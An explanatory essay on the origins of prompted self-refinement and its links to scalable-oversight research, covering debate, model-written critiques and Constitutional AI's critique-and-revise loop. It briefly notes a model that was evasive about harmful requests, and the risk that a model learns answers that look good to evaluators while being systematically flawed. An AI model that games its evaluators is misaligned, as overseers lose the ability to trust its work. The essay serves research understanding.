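# The origins of prompted self-refinement and its debt to AI oversight research

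## What is prompted self-refinement, and what would count as a debt to oversight research?

Prompted self-refinement improves a language model's output without further training. The model writes an answer, receives feedback on it (in many versions from the same model, given a different instruction), and uses the feedback to rewrite the answer. The cycle can repeat. Several research groups published such methods in the spring of 2023, including Reflexion, Self-Refine, self-debugging and CRITIC. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies Self-Refine as "test-time scaling", which covers techniques that use extra computation when a model answers rather than when it learns.

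At about the same time, AI safety researchers were studying model-written criticism for a different purpose, to help people supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check. The two bodies of work look alike, and the safety work came first. Whether the later methods took anything from it is a historical question, and stating it precisely requires some background.

### Prompts, examples and human feedback

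A language model is a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Users steer it with a prompt, which is the text that it continues. A prompt can be a bare instruction, or it can include a few worked examples of the task, which researchers call few-shot prompting. Prompting doesn't change the model itself, so the examples affect its output only while they are in the prompt. Fine-tuning, by contrast, adjusts the model's internal parameters on a set of examples, and the adjustment lasts.

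Titles sometimes blur the distinction. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) "teaches" a model to correct its own programs by putting demonstrations in the prompt. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Labash and Gopinath (2023) likewise showed their model two examples of a failed attempt, each with a good reflection on what went wrong, then asked it to reflect on one of its own failures.

A model trained only to predict text is hard to use for prompted self-refinement because it continues a request as readily as it answers one. The standard remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Anthropic, the AI company that developed Constitutional AI, explains in its summary of that work that in RLHF, crowdworkers choose between two outputs of a model, and developers use these preferences to fine-tune it. Developers usually first train a second model to predict which output people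 would prefer, then train the language model to score well according to that second model. The resulting model mostly does what people ask, including when they ask it to find fault with a draft.

### Why oversight researchers wanted critiques

RLHF works only to the extent that the people comparing outputs can tell which is better. They can do this for a short email, but checking a long program, or an answer full of facts that need looking up, takes time and expertise that a crowdworker may not have. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that if evaluators do not check carefully, a model might learn to give solutions that look good to them but are systematically flawed. Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check unaided.

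Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tried having a model write critiques, which are texts that say what is wrong with an output. A worker grading a program of two thousand lines may need a day to find a bug. If a model writes "line 412 reads one item past the end of the list", the worker only has to check line 412. The researchers were betting that judging a critique is easier than judging the whole answer, so people can train a model by judging its critiques and then use those critiques to help them judge whole answers. The paper's introduction credits the basic idea to three earlier proposals for using AI to help people evaluate AI: iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling.

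The safety motive was explicit from the start. OpenAI's 2022 announcement of the results, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, opens with the concern that future systems will do very difficult tasks and must still act as people intend. In a link post of the same title on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, someone who used to work with the team called AI help in noticing subtle problems a critical step in the most realistic current plans for aligning powerful systems.

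In oversight research, a person reads the critique to judge how good the answer was, and that judgment can then be used in training. In prompted self-refinement, the critique goes back into the model's own prompt to improve the next draft, and no person needs to see it. The distinction isn't clean, because Saunders and colleagues trained their models to improve answers as well as critique them. The models learned to rewrite an answer to address a critique, which they called conditional refinement, and to improve an answer without a critique, which they called direct refinement.

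### The loop

Here $x$ is the input, $M$ is the model and $y_t$ is the draft after $t$ rounds of rewriting. The prompts $p_{\text{gen}}$, $p_{\text{fb}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are for writing the first draft, criticising a draft and rewriting it.

$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}},\, x)$$

$$fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}},\, x,\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{ref}},\, x,\, y_t,\, fb_t)$$

The last two lines repeat until a stopping rule applies. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* mentions stopping after a fixed number of rounds $T$ or when the output appears to have stopped improving. Another option is to stop when the feedback contains no further corrections. All three formulas use the same $M$, and only the prompts differ.

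Take the task of writing a function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N. The first draft, $y_0$, might be a plain loop:

```python
def total(n):
    result = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        result += i
    return result
```

The model now gets its own code back with a request for criticism. Its feedback, $fb_0$, could run: the function is correct but slow, because it performs one addition for every number up to N, and the formula N(N+1)/2 gives the same sum directly. (Write the numbers out forwards, then backwards underneath, and add the two rows. Each of the N columns comes to N+1, so N(N+1) is twice the sum.) The model rewrites the function with the task, the old code and the criticism all in its prompt, and $y_1$ is a single line:

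```python
def total(n):
    return n * (n + 1) / 2
```

For N = 5, both versions give 15. For N = 1,000,000, the loop does a million additions, while the formula needs one addition, one multiplication and one division.

A second round might still find that the new function returns 15.0 where the old one returned 15, because the slash in Python always returns a decimal number. If the model points this out in $fb_1$, it uses Python's whole-number division, written `//`, in $y_2$ and finds no further faults in $fb_2$. The loop then stops after six calls to the model, three to write or rewrite the function and three to criticise it.

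Now suppose that $fb_0$ had wrongly given the formula as N(N−1)/2, which is 10 for N = 5. The rewriting step works from the feedback, so $y_1$ would quite likely be fast but incorrect, and a good draft would have become a bad one. Running the function once on a small case would have exposed the mistake. Outside feedback is a signal like this from beyond the model, such as a test result, a search result or a correct answer. In the formulas, it replaces the second line with $fb_t = F(x, y_t)$, where $F$ is whatever does the checking, such as a test run or a search engine. Self-correction without such a signal is intrinsic self-correction. Outside feedback can miss errors too. A test that compares the result with 15 would have passed the version that returns 15.0, because Python treats the two as equal, and only reading the code would have caught it.

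The extra calls add expense and delay. With a fixed number of rounds $T$, the model runs $1 + 2T$ times, so three rounds take seven calls. A cruder method, best-of-n, would use the same seven calls to sample seven separate answers and keep the one that scores highest. If the loop does no better than best-of-n, the criticism has not helped.

### The order of events

A paper can owe a debt only to earlier work, so the first step is to establish when the first version of each paper appeared. A reference added in a later version is poor evidence of where the idea came from, because authors revise their papers after hearing from colleagues and reviewers. The self-debugging paper got a second version in October 2023, and *CRITIC* (Gou et al., 2023) had gone through four versions by February 2024.

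Three more papers belong in the sequence with the critique paper and the prompted methods. *Constitutional AI* (2022) had a model criticise and rewrite its answers according to written principles, then trained the model on the rewrites, a stage known as constitutional revision. It uses the same loop as the prompted methods but adds training. Two sceptical papers followed in October 2023. Huang and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reported that models struggle to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes do worse after trying. Valmeekam and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, reached a similar conclusion about planning tasks.

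| First version | Work | Where the feedback comes from |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Saunders and colleagues | A model fine-tuned to write critiques, chiefly for human evaluators |
| December 2022 | *Constitutional AI* | The model itself, by written principles |
| March 2023 | Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues | A success-or-failure signal, plus the model's own reflection |
| March 2023 | Self-Refine | The same model that wrote the draft |
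| April 2023 | *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* | Results of running the code, plus the model's explanation of it |
| May 2023 | CRITIC, by Gou and colleagues | Tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter |
| October 2023 | Huang and colleagues | Test of self-correction in reasoning, with and without outside feedback |
| October 2023 | Valmeekam and colleagues | Test of a model's criticism of its own plans |

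Reflexion, Self-Refine and self-debugging appeared within a few weeks of each other. That is hardly long enough for one group to develop, test and write up a method in response to another's paper, so whatever the three have in common probably comes from something earlier. The critique paper had been public for nine months by then. Constitutional AI had been public for only three, but that may have been long enough to influence them.

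### Why likeness is not enough

The third formula takes a question, an answer and a critique, and yields a new answer. Conditional refinement, as Saunders and colleagues define it, has the same inputs and output. This match alone does not show that the later methods copied conditional refinement, since anyone who corrects a draft using comments, as teachers and editors have for centuries, will end up with the same three inputs.

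Computing also had its own versions. Program repair, the automatic correction of faulty code, has long used a cycle of testing and patching. Post-editing, the correction of a finished draft, began with the output of machine translation. Some later authors cite everyday habits rather than any research tradition. The abstract of *CRITIC* cites as inspiration the way people check facts with a search engine or debug code with an interpreter, and the 2025 survey likewise traces Self-Refine to the way people revise a draft. These accounts deserve only moderate trust, because authors write introductions after the work is done and a familiar analogy makes a good opening, but they are at least as plausible as unacknowledged borrowing from oversight research.

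A shared arbitrary choice, one that a second inventor would have had no particular reason to make, is evidence that one method of self-refinement descends from another. Scholars use the same reasoning to reconstruct the family tree of old manuscripts. Two copies that share a peculiar mistake are probably related, but a shared correct reading proves nothing because both scribes may simply have got it right. Saunders and colleagues, for instance, trained a separate yes-or-no judgement of whether an answer contains any flaw, and named it "critiqueability". If a later method used the same check under the same name, that would be strong evidence of descent, whereas merely asking for feedback would not be.

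### Four kinds of debt

Similarity aside, a debt to oversight research could take four forms, and a method may have one without the others.

The most visible kind of debt is cited work, where a paper names earlier work on oversight as a source of its idea. The evidence is a reference in the paper's first version, together with the sentence around it. Such a sentence can make the connection with oversight explicit. For example, the first motive listed in *Constitutional AI* is to study simple ways of using AI systems to help supervise other AIs, "and thus *scale supervision*".

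Reuse of a procedure is harder to fake or deny. The later group takes over a prompt, a dataset, a set of tasks or a piece of code, and the proof is matching material or an acknowledgement. Reflexion is a clear case, though it borrowed from work outside oversight research. Shinn and colleagues built their agent on ReAct, a prompting method that mixes written reasoning with actions, and used the same hand-picked examples as the ReAct study to reproduce its baseline. Saunders and colleagues released their training data, with tens of thousands of human-written critiques, refinements and judgements of critiques, and a group that trained on it would clearly have owed them a debt. But a prompted method needs no training data, so it could take the whole idea without leaving this kind of evidence.

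Ideas can also pass through shared people and institutions. Someone who worked on critiques for oversight may move to another project, advise its authors or work in the same building. Author lists, affiliations and acknowledgements can show whether such a connection existed, but not whether an idea passed through it. The lack of a connection is also weak evidence against influence, because OpenAI had put its results on a public web page. The first version of Reflexion lists authors at Northeastern University and MIT, none of whom appears on the critique paper. This rules out a shared author, but the Reflexion team could still have read about the idea.

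The last possible debt is reliance on models produced by alignment training. If a loop works only because the model has learned from human feedback to follow instructions, then the method depends on that training, whether or not its inventors ever thought about it. Showing this debt requires the exact model behind each experiment, a record of how its developer trained it, and ideally a comparison with a model that lacked the training. Shinn and colleagues give their model as "GPT-3.0", which leaves its training unclear because OpenAI offered both plain and instruction-trained models under the GPT-3 name. Even if the reliance were proven, the debt would be to RLHF rather than to oversight research itself. RLHF is a product of alignment research, but scalable oversight was meant to overcome its limits. Any other application of the same model, such as a poetry generator, would owe the same debt.

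Citations are the easiest of the four to count and to misread. Authors cite for many reasons, often to say how their own work differs. In its introduction, *Reflexion* cites earlier systems that relied on a person to redirect the model after its errors, and criticizes them for not being fully autonomous. Shinn and colleagues then designed a simple rule to replace the person. Counting those references as influences would get the relation backwards, or at best half right, since what researchers set out to replace does shape what they build. *Constitutional AI* both builds on and replaces earlier work, citing the founding work on RLHF as a method that it "improves upon, and partially replaces". Missing citations are no more reliable, because authors leave out what they consider common knowledge. By spring 2023, some months after ChatGPT's release, many people had probably asked a chatbot to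 check its own answer without having read a paper on the subject.

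## What had oversight research found about model critiques by 2022?

Oversight researchers began to seek models that point out flaws in 2018, with the proposals for debate, recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification. No model could do this well until several years later. In 2022, researchers ran experiments with capable language models, and in some of them a model already rewrote its own answers.

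### Why supervision seemed to need a critic

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sorted tasks by how much a person can contribute to training. On the easiest tasks, a person can show the system what to do. On harder ones, the person cannot do the task but can recognise success, as with a robot learning a backflip. On still harder tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. For these, Irving and colleagues imagined a system that learns both to give answers and to point out flaws. A reported flaw may be bogus, so another system has to be able to challenge the criticism, and so on.

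Debate turns this regress into a game. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. If the question is where to go on holiday, one system might propose Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska side objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali side replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person never sees a full list of pros and cons and only has to judge the outcome of this exchange.

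A little logic shows what the critic adds. Let $H$ be the person's verdict on a question $q$, with 1 for approval. Without a critic, the system only has to find some answer $x$ for which $H(q, x) = 1$, and a persuasive wrong answer will do. With a critic that can raise any objection $y$, the answer has to survive all of them:

$$\exists x\, \forall y\;\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

Irving and colleagues proved that if a fast algorithm replaces the human judge and both sides play perfectly, longer debates let the judge settle questions far beyond what it could solve alone. They offered the proof only as an analogy. Whether debate works with real people depends on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they thought experiments should test. Their only experiment used images instead of language. Competing agents tried to convince an image classifier that saw only a few pixels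 of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, the competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, relied on a similar premise, that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They admitted exceptions, such as questions with a bare yes-or-no answer, but judging is usually easier again if the answer comes with an explanation. In their scheme, the user's feedback trains a model of what the user wants, and an AI agent then learns to satisfy that model. When tasks become too complex for the user to evaluate, an agent from the previous round helps, which makes the scheme recursive. That agent can act as a critic by reporting faults in the new agent's work.

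Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed the remaining method, iterated amplification. It also gives the human judge AI helpers, and Irving and colleagues thought it and debate were similar enough to combine.

For some years, experiments lagged behind the theory. Saunders and colleagues list several debate-like trials with human debaters on realistic tasks and call the results generally mixed. They thought models had only recently become large enough to criticise realistic work.

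Three groups published experiments on critique or self-evaluation with language models between April and July 2022. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, had people write criticism and a model revise the text in response. Saunders and colleagues trained a model to write both the criticism and the revision. At Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked models whether their own answers were right.

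| Study | Who criticised or judged | Who rewrote | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues, April | People | A prompted model, whose rewrites then trained another model | Better answers |
| Saunders and colleagues, June | A fine-tuned model | The same fine-tuned model | Better judgement by people |
| Kadavath and colleagues, July | A prompted model and, in a separate experiment, a fine-tuned one | Nobody | Better judgement by the model of its own answers |

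Each group's method had some parts of prompted self-refinement and at least one part that the later methods dropped. No group prompted a single model to write an answer, criticise it in words and rewrite it.

### How much a model's critiques helped people

Saunders and colleagues chose topic-based summarisation, in which a summary covers one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Their contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about some 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages.

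Training went in rounds, starting with a model that learned to write summaries by imitating the human ones. The contractors then criticised and improved the model's summaries, and the next model learned from their work. Finally, they marked which of the model's own critiques were valid and helpful, and the model learned to predict those marks. For topic-based summarisation alone, the training set contained 15,277 critiques, 14,323 refinements, 31,279 judgements of whether a summary had any flaw and 41,724 judgements of whether a critique was helpful. Because a single model learned all the tasks together, the researchers expected any information it had about a mistake when writing to be available when it critiqued.

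To test whether the critiques helped, they asked labellers to write down every flaw they could find in a summary. Some labellers worked alone. Others also saw eight critiques from the best model, each with the model's own estimate of its helpfulness, and could adopt one with a click and then edit it. The passages were long, roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, so that the help could make a difference.

Labellers assisted by model critiques found about 50% more flaws. They took slightly longer, but only because they wrote more, and they edited just 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. Labellers working alone found flaws in 54% of model-written summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while assisted labellers found flaws in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but assisted labellers also found more major and critical ones. In an earlier trial,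 labellers found more flaws when they saw more critiques, averaging 0.74 with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight.

The low rate of editing may mean that the critiques were good or that the labellers accepted them uncritically. Saunders and colleagues could partly separate these explanations because they had asked some contractors to write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and then check what the labellers had found. With assistance, labellers caught the planted flaw 45% of the time, against 27% without. The contractors judged 71% of the assisted labellers' critiques valid, against 73% for those who worked alone. If labellers had been accepting bad critiques, that share would have dropped. However, these contractors came from the same pool as the people whose critiques had trained the model, so the model may have been good mainly at reproducing what this group tends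 to notice.

The task was also easy. A labeller needed at most about ten minutes, which Saunders and colleagues list among their own limitations.

Saunders and colleagues also compared their fine-tuned critic with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback to follow instructions. This was a side comparison in their paper, but it matters more for the later history because they only prompted InstructGPT to write critiques. Its critiques were less helpful than the fine-tuned model's, and human critiques were better than both. Yet Saunders and colleagues called the prompted critiques surprisingly helpful for a model with no training on the task, and noted that InstructGPT could criticise well even without worked examples. So by June 2022, readers of the paper could learn that a model could write helpful critiques without training on tens of thousands of human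 examples.

### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

A critic that senses a bad answer but cannot name the fault is of little use to a human judge. Saunders and colleagues therefore measured three abilities of the same model on one scale, the quality of the answer that each ability leads to:

- **Generating (G):** the average quality of a single answer sampled from the model.
- **Discriminating (D):** the quality of the better of two sampled answers, as chosen by the model's own score for whether an answer contains a flaw.
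- **Critiquing (C):** the quality of the better of two sampled answers, where the model writes a critique of each, a person judges how valid and severe the critiques are, and the answer with the milder critique wins.

The definitions allow any number of samples, but the main results use two. A gap is the difference between two of these quantities, and the critique-discrimination gap is $D - C$. A positive value means the model can tell that an answer is poor more reliably than it can explain the problem.

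One way to measure quality is to count how often people prefer the chosen answer to one picked at random from the same pair. A perfect chooser scores only 75%, because half the time the random pick is the same answer, which counts as half a win, and half the time it is the worse one, which counts as a full win: $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75$. If discrimination scored 65% on this scale and critiquing 58%, the gap would be seven points.

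On summarisation, the gap between detection and criticism was positive and stayed about the same as models grew. Larger models became better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. On artificial tasks with known answers, the gap was positive for a logic puzzle but negative for addition and reading comprehension questions. Saunders and colleagues attribute the negative cases to the fact that a person (or, on the artificial tasks, a program) checks each critique, so the model can try a complaint it has little confidence in and lose nothing if it is wrong. The scoring model gets no such check. On summarisation the critic did worse despite this advantage, which makes the gap there harder to dismiss.

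The gap may still overstate how well the model can detect flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the scoring model might mark an answer down because it reads like the work of a careless labeller, without having detected anything wrong.

They also tried something close to a two-step debate. The model had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones by rating how helpful the best critique of each was. Sampling more critiques improved the results, but they levelled off below what the model achieved by scoring the summaries for flaws directly. They concluded that a naive version of debate would probably do worse on this task than ordinary training on human judgements. Larger models might change that, as might a score that gave severe faults more weight than minor ones.

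Kadavath and colleagues had models judge their own answers without writing critiques. They sampled an answer from a model, then showed the model the question and the answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. They took the probability the model gave to "True" as its estimate of the chance that the answer was right, and called this P(True). They mostly tested language models without RLHF, the largest with 52 billion parameters, on trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems, programming and guessing the last word of a passage.

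When the largest model gave one of its answers more than a 50% chance of being correct, that answer was far more likely to be correct than its average answer, and this advantage grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that models improve at verifying faster than they improve at generating. With no worked examples in the prompt, the models' estimates, called P(True), mostly stayed near 50% and were uninformative. With twenty examples, they matched the actual rate of correct answers reasonably well. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped, though less for programs and long solutions than for short answers. Models had more trouble judging their own answers than those of smaller models.

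These results support self-refinement less than they seem to. If a model keeps only the answers it rates highly, it also drops the questions it finds hard, so accuracy rises even if it can't distinguish good and bad answers to the same question. Saunders and colleagues had raised this problem a month earlier and avoided it by always comparing answers to a single question. Self-refinement depends on such comparisons, because the model has to judge whether a revised draft is better than the previous one.

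In a separate experiment, Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. They sampled thirty answers to each trivia question and trained the models on how many were right. On new trivia questions, the largest model separated those it could answer from those it couldn't with a score of 0.864, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the last-word task, which it had not been trained on, it scored only 0.606. The long-term goal was honest AI, and a system can report its confidence truthfully only if it can judge what it knows. They also hoped that models could use such self-evaluation to supervise themselves and one another. They did not ask a model to try again after judging its own answer wrong.

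### Rewriting with and without a critique

Scheurer and colleagues used rewriting to address a limitation of RLHF. When a person compares two outputs, the developer learns only which one the person prefers. A few sentences of criticism carry much more information, but standard RLHF can't use them. The researchers therefore had a language model use the criticism to improve the text, then trained on the improved version.

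The procedure has three steps. A person writes feedback on a model's output for a given input. A model then receives the input, output and feedback in a prompt and samples twenty refinements. Finally, a scoring function picks the refinement closest in meaning to the feedback, on the reasoning that feedback often describes what the better text would contain, and the selected refinements become training data for GPT-3. The second step has the same inputs and output as the rewriting step of prompted self-refinement, although the feedback came from a person. Scheurer and colleagues did this step with a prompt alone, asking for "an improved summary that incorporates the feedback".

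Before trying this on real text, they tested whether models could follow feedback at all. They gave models sentences containing up to ten offensive words and asked them to remove up to three specified words and change nothing else.

| Estimated size (parameters) | GPT-3, exactly right | InstructGPT, exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
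| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

Only the largest models did this consistently. Plain GPT-3 did about as well as InstructGPT, so performance on this narrow task depended on model size rather than training on human feedback.

The main experiment used 100 Reddit posts. InstructGPT wrote the first summaries and the refinements, and two of the researchers wrote the feedback. Evaluators preferred the selected refinements to the first summaries 67% of the time. After fine-tuning on the 100 refinements, GPT-3 wrote summaries that the evaluator preferred to the Reddit users' own about 51% of the time, compared with 44% after fine-tuning on the unrefined summaries and 35% for InstructGPT without fine-tuning. These results are uncertain because the final comparison covered 100 posts and was judged by one of the researchers. Scheurer and colleagues planned a larger evaluation to confirm them.

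As a control, they also asked the model to improve its summary without feedback, which is direct refinement by prompt. It often returned an exact copy of the first draft. The selected refinements included points from the human feedback 72% of the time, whereas the model working without feedback included at least one of those points only 15% of the time. On this evidence, a prompted InstructGPT could use criticism but could not do much without it. The weakness may have depended on the set-up, since refinement without feedback scored higher in the follow-up study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), which used different prompts and a different method of choosing refinements.

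Saunders and colleagues ran the experiment closest to self-refinement in this literature. They used it as another check on the quality of the critiques, since a useful critique should lead to a better rewrite. They trained a model on human rewrites that mostly answered human critiques, then had it revise its own summaries, either after reading its own critique (conditional refinement) or without one (direct refinement). Labellers compared the revisions with the original summaries.

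The comparison included two safeguards, both relying on scores that the model had learned from human labels. In some runs, the model wrote several critiques and used only the one it rated most helpful. The system could also reject a rewritten summary if the model's own flaw score did not favour it over the old one.

Whether refinement worked again depended on model size. Small models gained little or nothing from either kind of refinement, and those rewriting from critiques did exceptionally badly when they weren't allowed to keep the original summary. For the larger models, both kinds clearly beat the original.

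Refining an answer with a critique (conditional refinement) seemed to beat refining it without one (direct refinement) only when the model had chosen its best critique from several. The published samples suggest this is because a model that can describe a flaw can often fix it without writing a critique first. In one sample, the model had summarised a story's setting as a medieval kingdom and left out that the story takes place in the video game Minecraft. Its critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, and the conditional rewrite added this. The direct rewrite added it too.

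Saunders and colleagues also compared refining from critiques with best-of-8, in which the model writes eight answers and keeps the one with the best flaw score. Refining from a critique chosen from eight requires ten texts, counting the original answer, the critiques and the rewrite. They considered the two methods roughly equal in computation, and the resulting answers were roughly equal in quality. Writing eight direct refinements of the same answer and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well as refining from critiques. The results were noisy, and the paper hedged every comparison.

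These findings fit the gap between a model's ability to detect flaws and its ability to explain them. Picking the best of eight rewrites relies on detection, while picking the best of eight critiques relies on explanation, and the model was better at detection on this task. Anyone who cared only about the final answer had reason to leave out the critiques, but they were still useful to oversight researchers because a person could read them.

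Saunders and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to give refinement a modest place. In an appendix, they rank training methods by the difficulty of the problems they would let people supervise. Debate and recursive reward modelling rank high, since people only have to recognise a good critique. Iterative refinement, in which people repeatedly edit the model's answers, ranks at the bottom with plain imitation because people must supply the answers themselves. Saunders and colleagues thought refinement might be powerful when the model was limited mainly by computing power, but would become less useful as models improved.

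Saunders and colleagues did suggest running several rounds of refinement, combined with best-of-n, as future work. Their critique paper is therefore a possible source for the repeated cycle as well as the single rewrite, but not the only one. They cite earlier work on learning from natural language feedback in computer vision and program synthesis, as well as the study by Scheurer and colleagues, and they mention a study that used language models to fix security vulnerabilities in code.

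The researchers knew one another. Saunders and colleagues thank four of the six researchers on the Scheurer study for discussions about their project, and Scheurer and colleagues thank Jeff Wu, one of Saunders's co-authors at OpenAI. Jan Leike worked on both the 2018 reward modelling proposal and the critique paper. Ethan Perez, last author of the Scheurer study, also co-wrote the paper by Kadavath and colleagues. So by July 2022, five months before Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, its researchers included someone who had already prompted a model to rewrite its output from written criticism.

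## How did constitutional revision turn critiques into training data?

In December 2022, Yuntao Bai and fifty co-authors at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*. A single prompted model drafted, criticised and rewrote responses, and another model then learned from the rewrites.

The immediate problem for Bai and colleagues was that Anthropic's previous model was evasive. It had learned from human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and crowdworkers had rewarded it for evasive replies to harmful requests. After one objectionable question, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would decline harmful requests and explain why. They kept the human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with a short list of written principles and a few worked examples, which together they called a constitution.

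### From a harmful answer to a training example

The procedure starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful and nothing more, so it tends to go along with bad requests. The researchers give it a prompt from red teaming, an exercise in which crowdworkers try to bait a model into harmful output. In the paper's main example, a user wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. (The researchers made up the advice.)

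The researchers then add a fixed instruction to the conversation. It begins "Identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful" and lists other faults, such as racist, toxic or illegal content. The model generates a critique stating that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The next instruction begins "Please rewrite the assistant response to remove any and all harmful" and repeats the list of faults. The revised response strongly advises against the hack and warns of legal trouble.

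Finally, the researchers discard the draft, the critique and both instructions, and place the rewritten answer directly after the user's question. The result has the same format as the original exchange, so it can go through the procedure again.

A principle in this scheme is a pair of instructions, one asking for a critique and one for a revision. Bai and colleagues wrote sixteen pairs, in what they admit was an ad hoc way. Many of them ask about harm in general. Others are narrower and ask whether the answer would suit young children, whether it shows gender bias, or whether a sensitive friend or therapist might have said it. Each round uses a randomly chosen pair. If $k$ is the pair for that round, the earlier formulas for the loop become

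$$fb_t = M(p^{\text{fb}}_{k},\, x,\, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(p^{\text{ref}}_{k},\, x,\, y_t,\, fb_t), \qquad t = 0, 1, 2, 3.$$

The model sometimes wrote a critique where a revision should go, or the reverse. Bai and colleagues fixed this with few-shot prompting, using five worked examples. In two of them, the critique lists no problems and the revision repeats the answer word for word, which shows the model that it may leave a good answer unchanged. Another example, about Mercury's orbit, deals with accuracy instead of harm. Its critique separates the claims that deserve confidence from those that are probably false. So the team already had a prompt for general self-correction, although they used it only to make the model's output more consistent.

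The scale was large for the time:

| Training material | Number |
|---|---|
| Red-team prompts written by people | 42,496 |
| Red-team prompts written by a model | 140,335 |
| Red-team prompts in total | 182,831 |
| Revisions per red-team prompt | 4 |
| Helpfulness prompts written by people | 135,296 |
| Answers per helpfulness prompt | 2 |

The helpfulness answers came unrevised from the helpful model and were included to keep the new model useful. The paper is inconsistent about which revisions went into training. Its introduction describes fine-tuning on the final revision for each prompt, while its methods section describes using the revisions from every round. The second account fits better with the experiments, in which the team also trained a series of models on the revisions up to round one, two, three or four. If all the revisions were used, the training set held 731,324 rewritten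 answers and 270,592 helpfulness answers.

The model that learned from this material was a plain pre-trained model, not the helpful model that had written it. Fine-tuning adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the chosen answers more probable:

$$\theta' = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{(x,\,y)} \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a revised (or helpful) answer to it. The critiques are not in the sum, so they affect the trained model only by changing the revisions. It therefore matters whether the critiques changed the revisions at all.

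### What the rewriting achieved

Bai and colleagues measured harmlessness with a 52-billion-parameter preference model, the kind used in RLHF, trained on human comparisons to predict people's choices. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, from the first draft to the fourth rewrite, while scores for pure helpfulness fell. They advised treating these trends with caution because preference models become less reliable at high scores.

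The samples show less even progress. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, but the benefit of later ones was harder to see. In one published sample, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The draft gives tips, and the first rewrite replaces them with advice against theft and a mention of food banks. The second critique calls this response perfect, and the rewrite hardly changes it. The third critique asks for a statement that theft is illegal, which the answer already included. The fourth says that talk of illegality is too intense for young children, so the last rewrite removes it. Randomly chosen principles can conflict, and a loop with a fixed number of rounds continues after the useful revisions are done.

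Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness score either. Bai and colleagues expected a longer list to make the answers more varied and so help with later training, but they did not measure this.

Crowdworkers then talked to the fine-tuned model and compared its replies with those of other models. They found it more helpful and more harmless than a plain pre-trained model. It was less helpful than both RLHF models. It was more harmless than the RLHF model trained only for helpfulness, but less harmless than the one trained with human labels for harm.

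In the reinforcement learning from AI feedback stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each red-team prompt. Another model then picks the less harmful answer in a multiple-choice question that includes one of sixteen further principles. These choices, mixed with human judgements of helpfulness, train a preference model, and the rest proceeds as in RLHF. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models significantly more harmless than both the RLHF models and the model trained on revisions alone. This stage involves no critiques or rewrites, although in one variant the judging model reasons step by step before choosing.

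### Did the critique do the work?

Bai and colleagues tested skipping the critique and instructing the model only to rewrite its draft. They compared these direct revisions with critiqued ones using the same preference model's harmlessness score. The critiqued revisions generally scored higher for small models, but only slightly higher for large ones. Even at 52 billion parameters, many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions that followed them were generally more harmless than the drafts.

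For large models, then, the critique contributed little, probably because the revision instruction already lists the faults to remove, even when the model skips the critique. The InstructGPT model in the Scheurer study, which did badly at rewriting without feedback, had no such list, and a point missing from a summary is harder to guess than the harm in helping a burglar. Saunders and colleagues had also found that larger models gained from rewriting with or without a critique.

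This comparison has limits. A polite refusal with a reason fixes most of these harmful answers, regardless of the critique. No such general fix exists for a mistake in a long calculation, which the model has to find first. The preference model might also miss real differences between answers it scores near the top of its range, where Bai and colleagues trusted it least. They compared only the revisions and did not train a second model on direct revisions to see whether it behaved differently. They also did not compare the loop with best-of-n, so the results don't show whether four rounds of rewriting were worth the extra calls.

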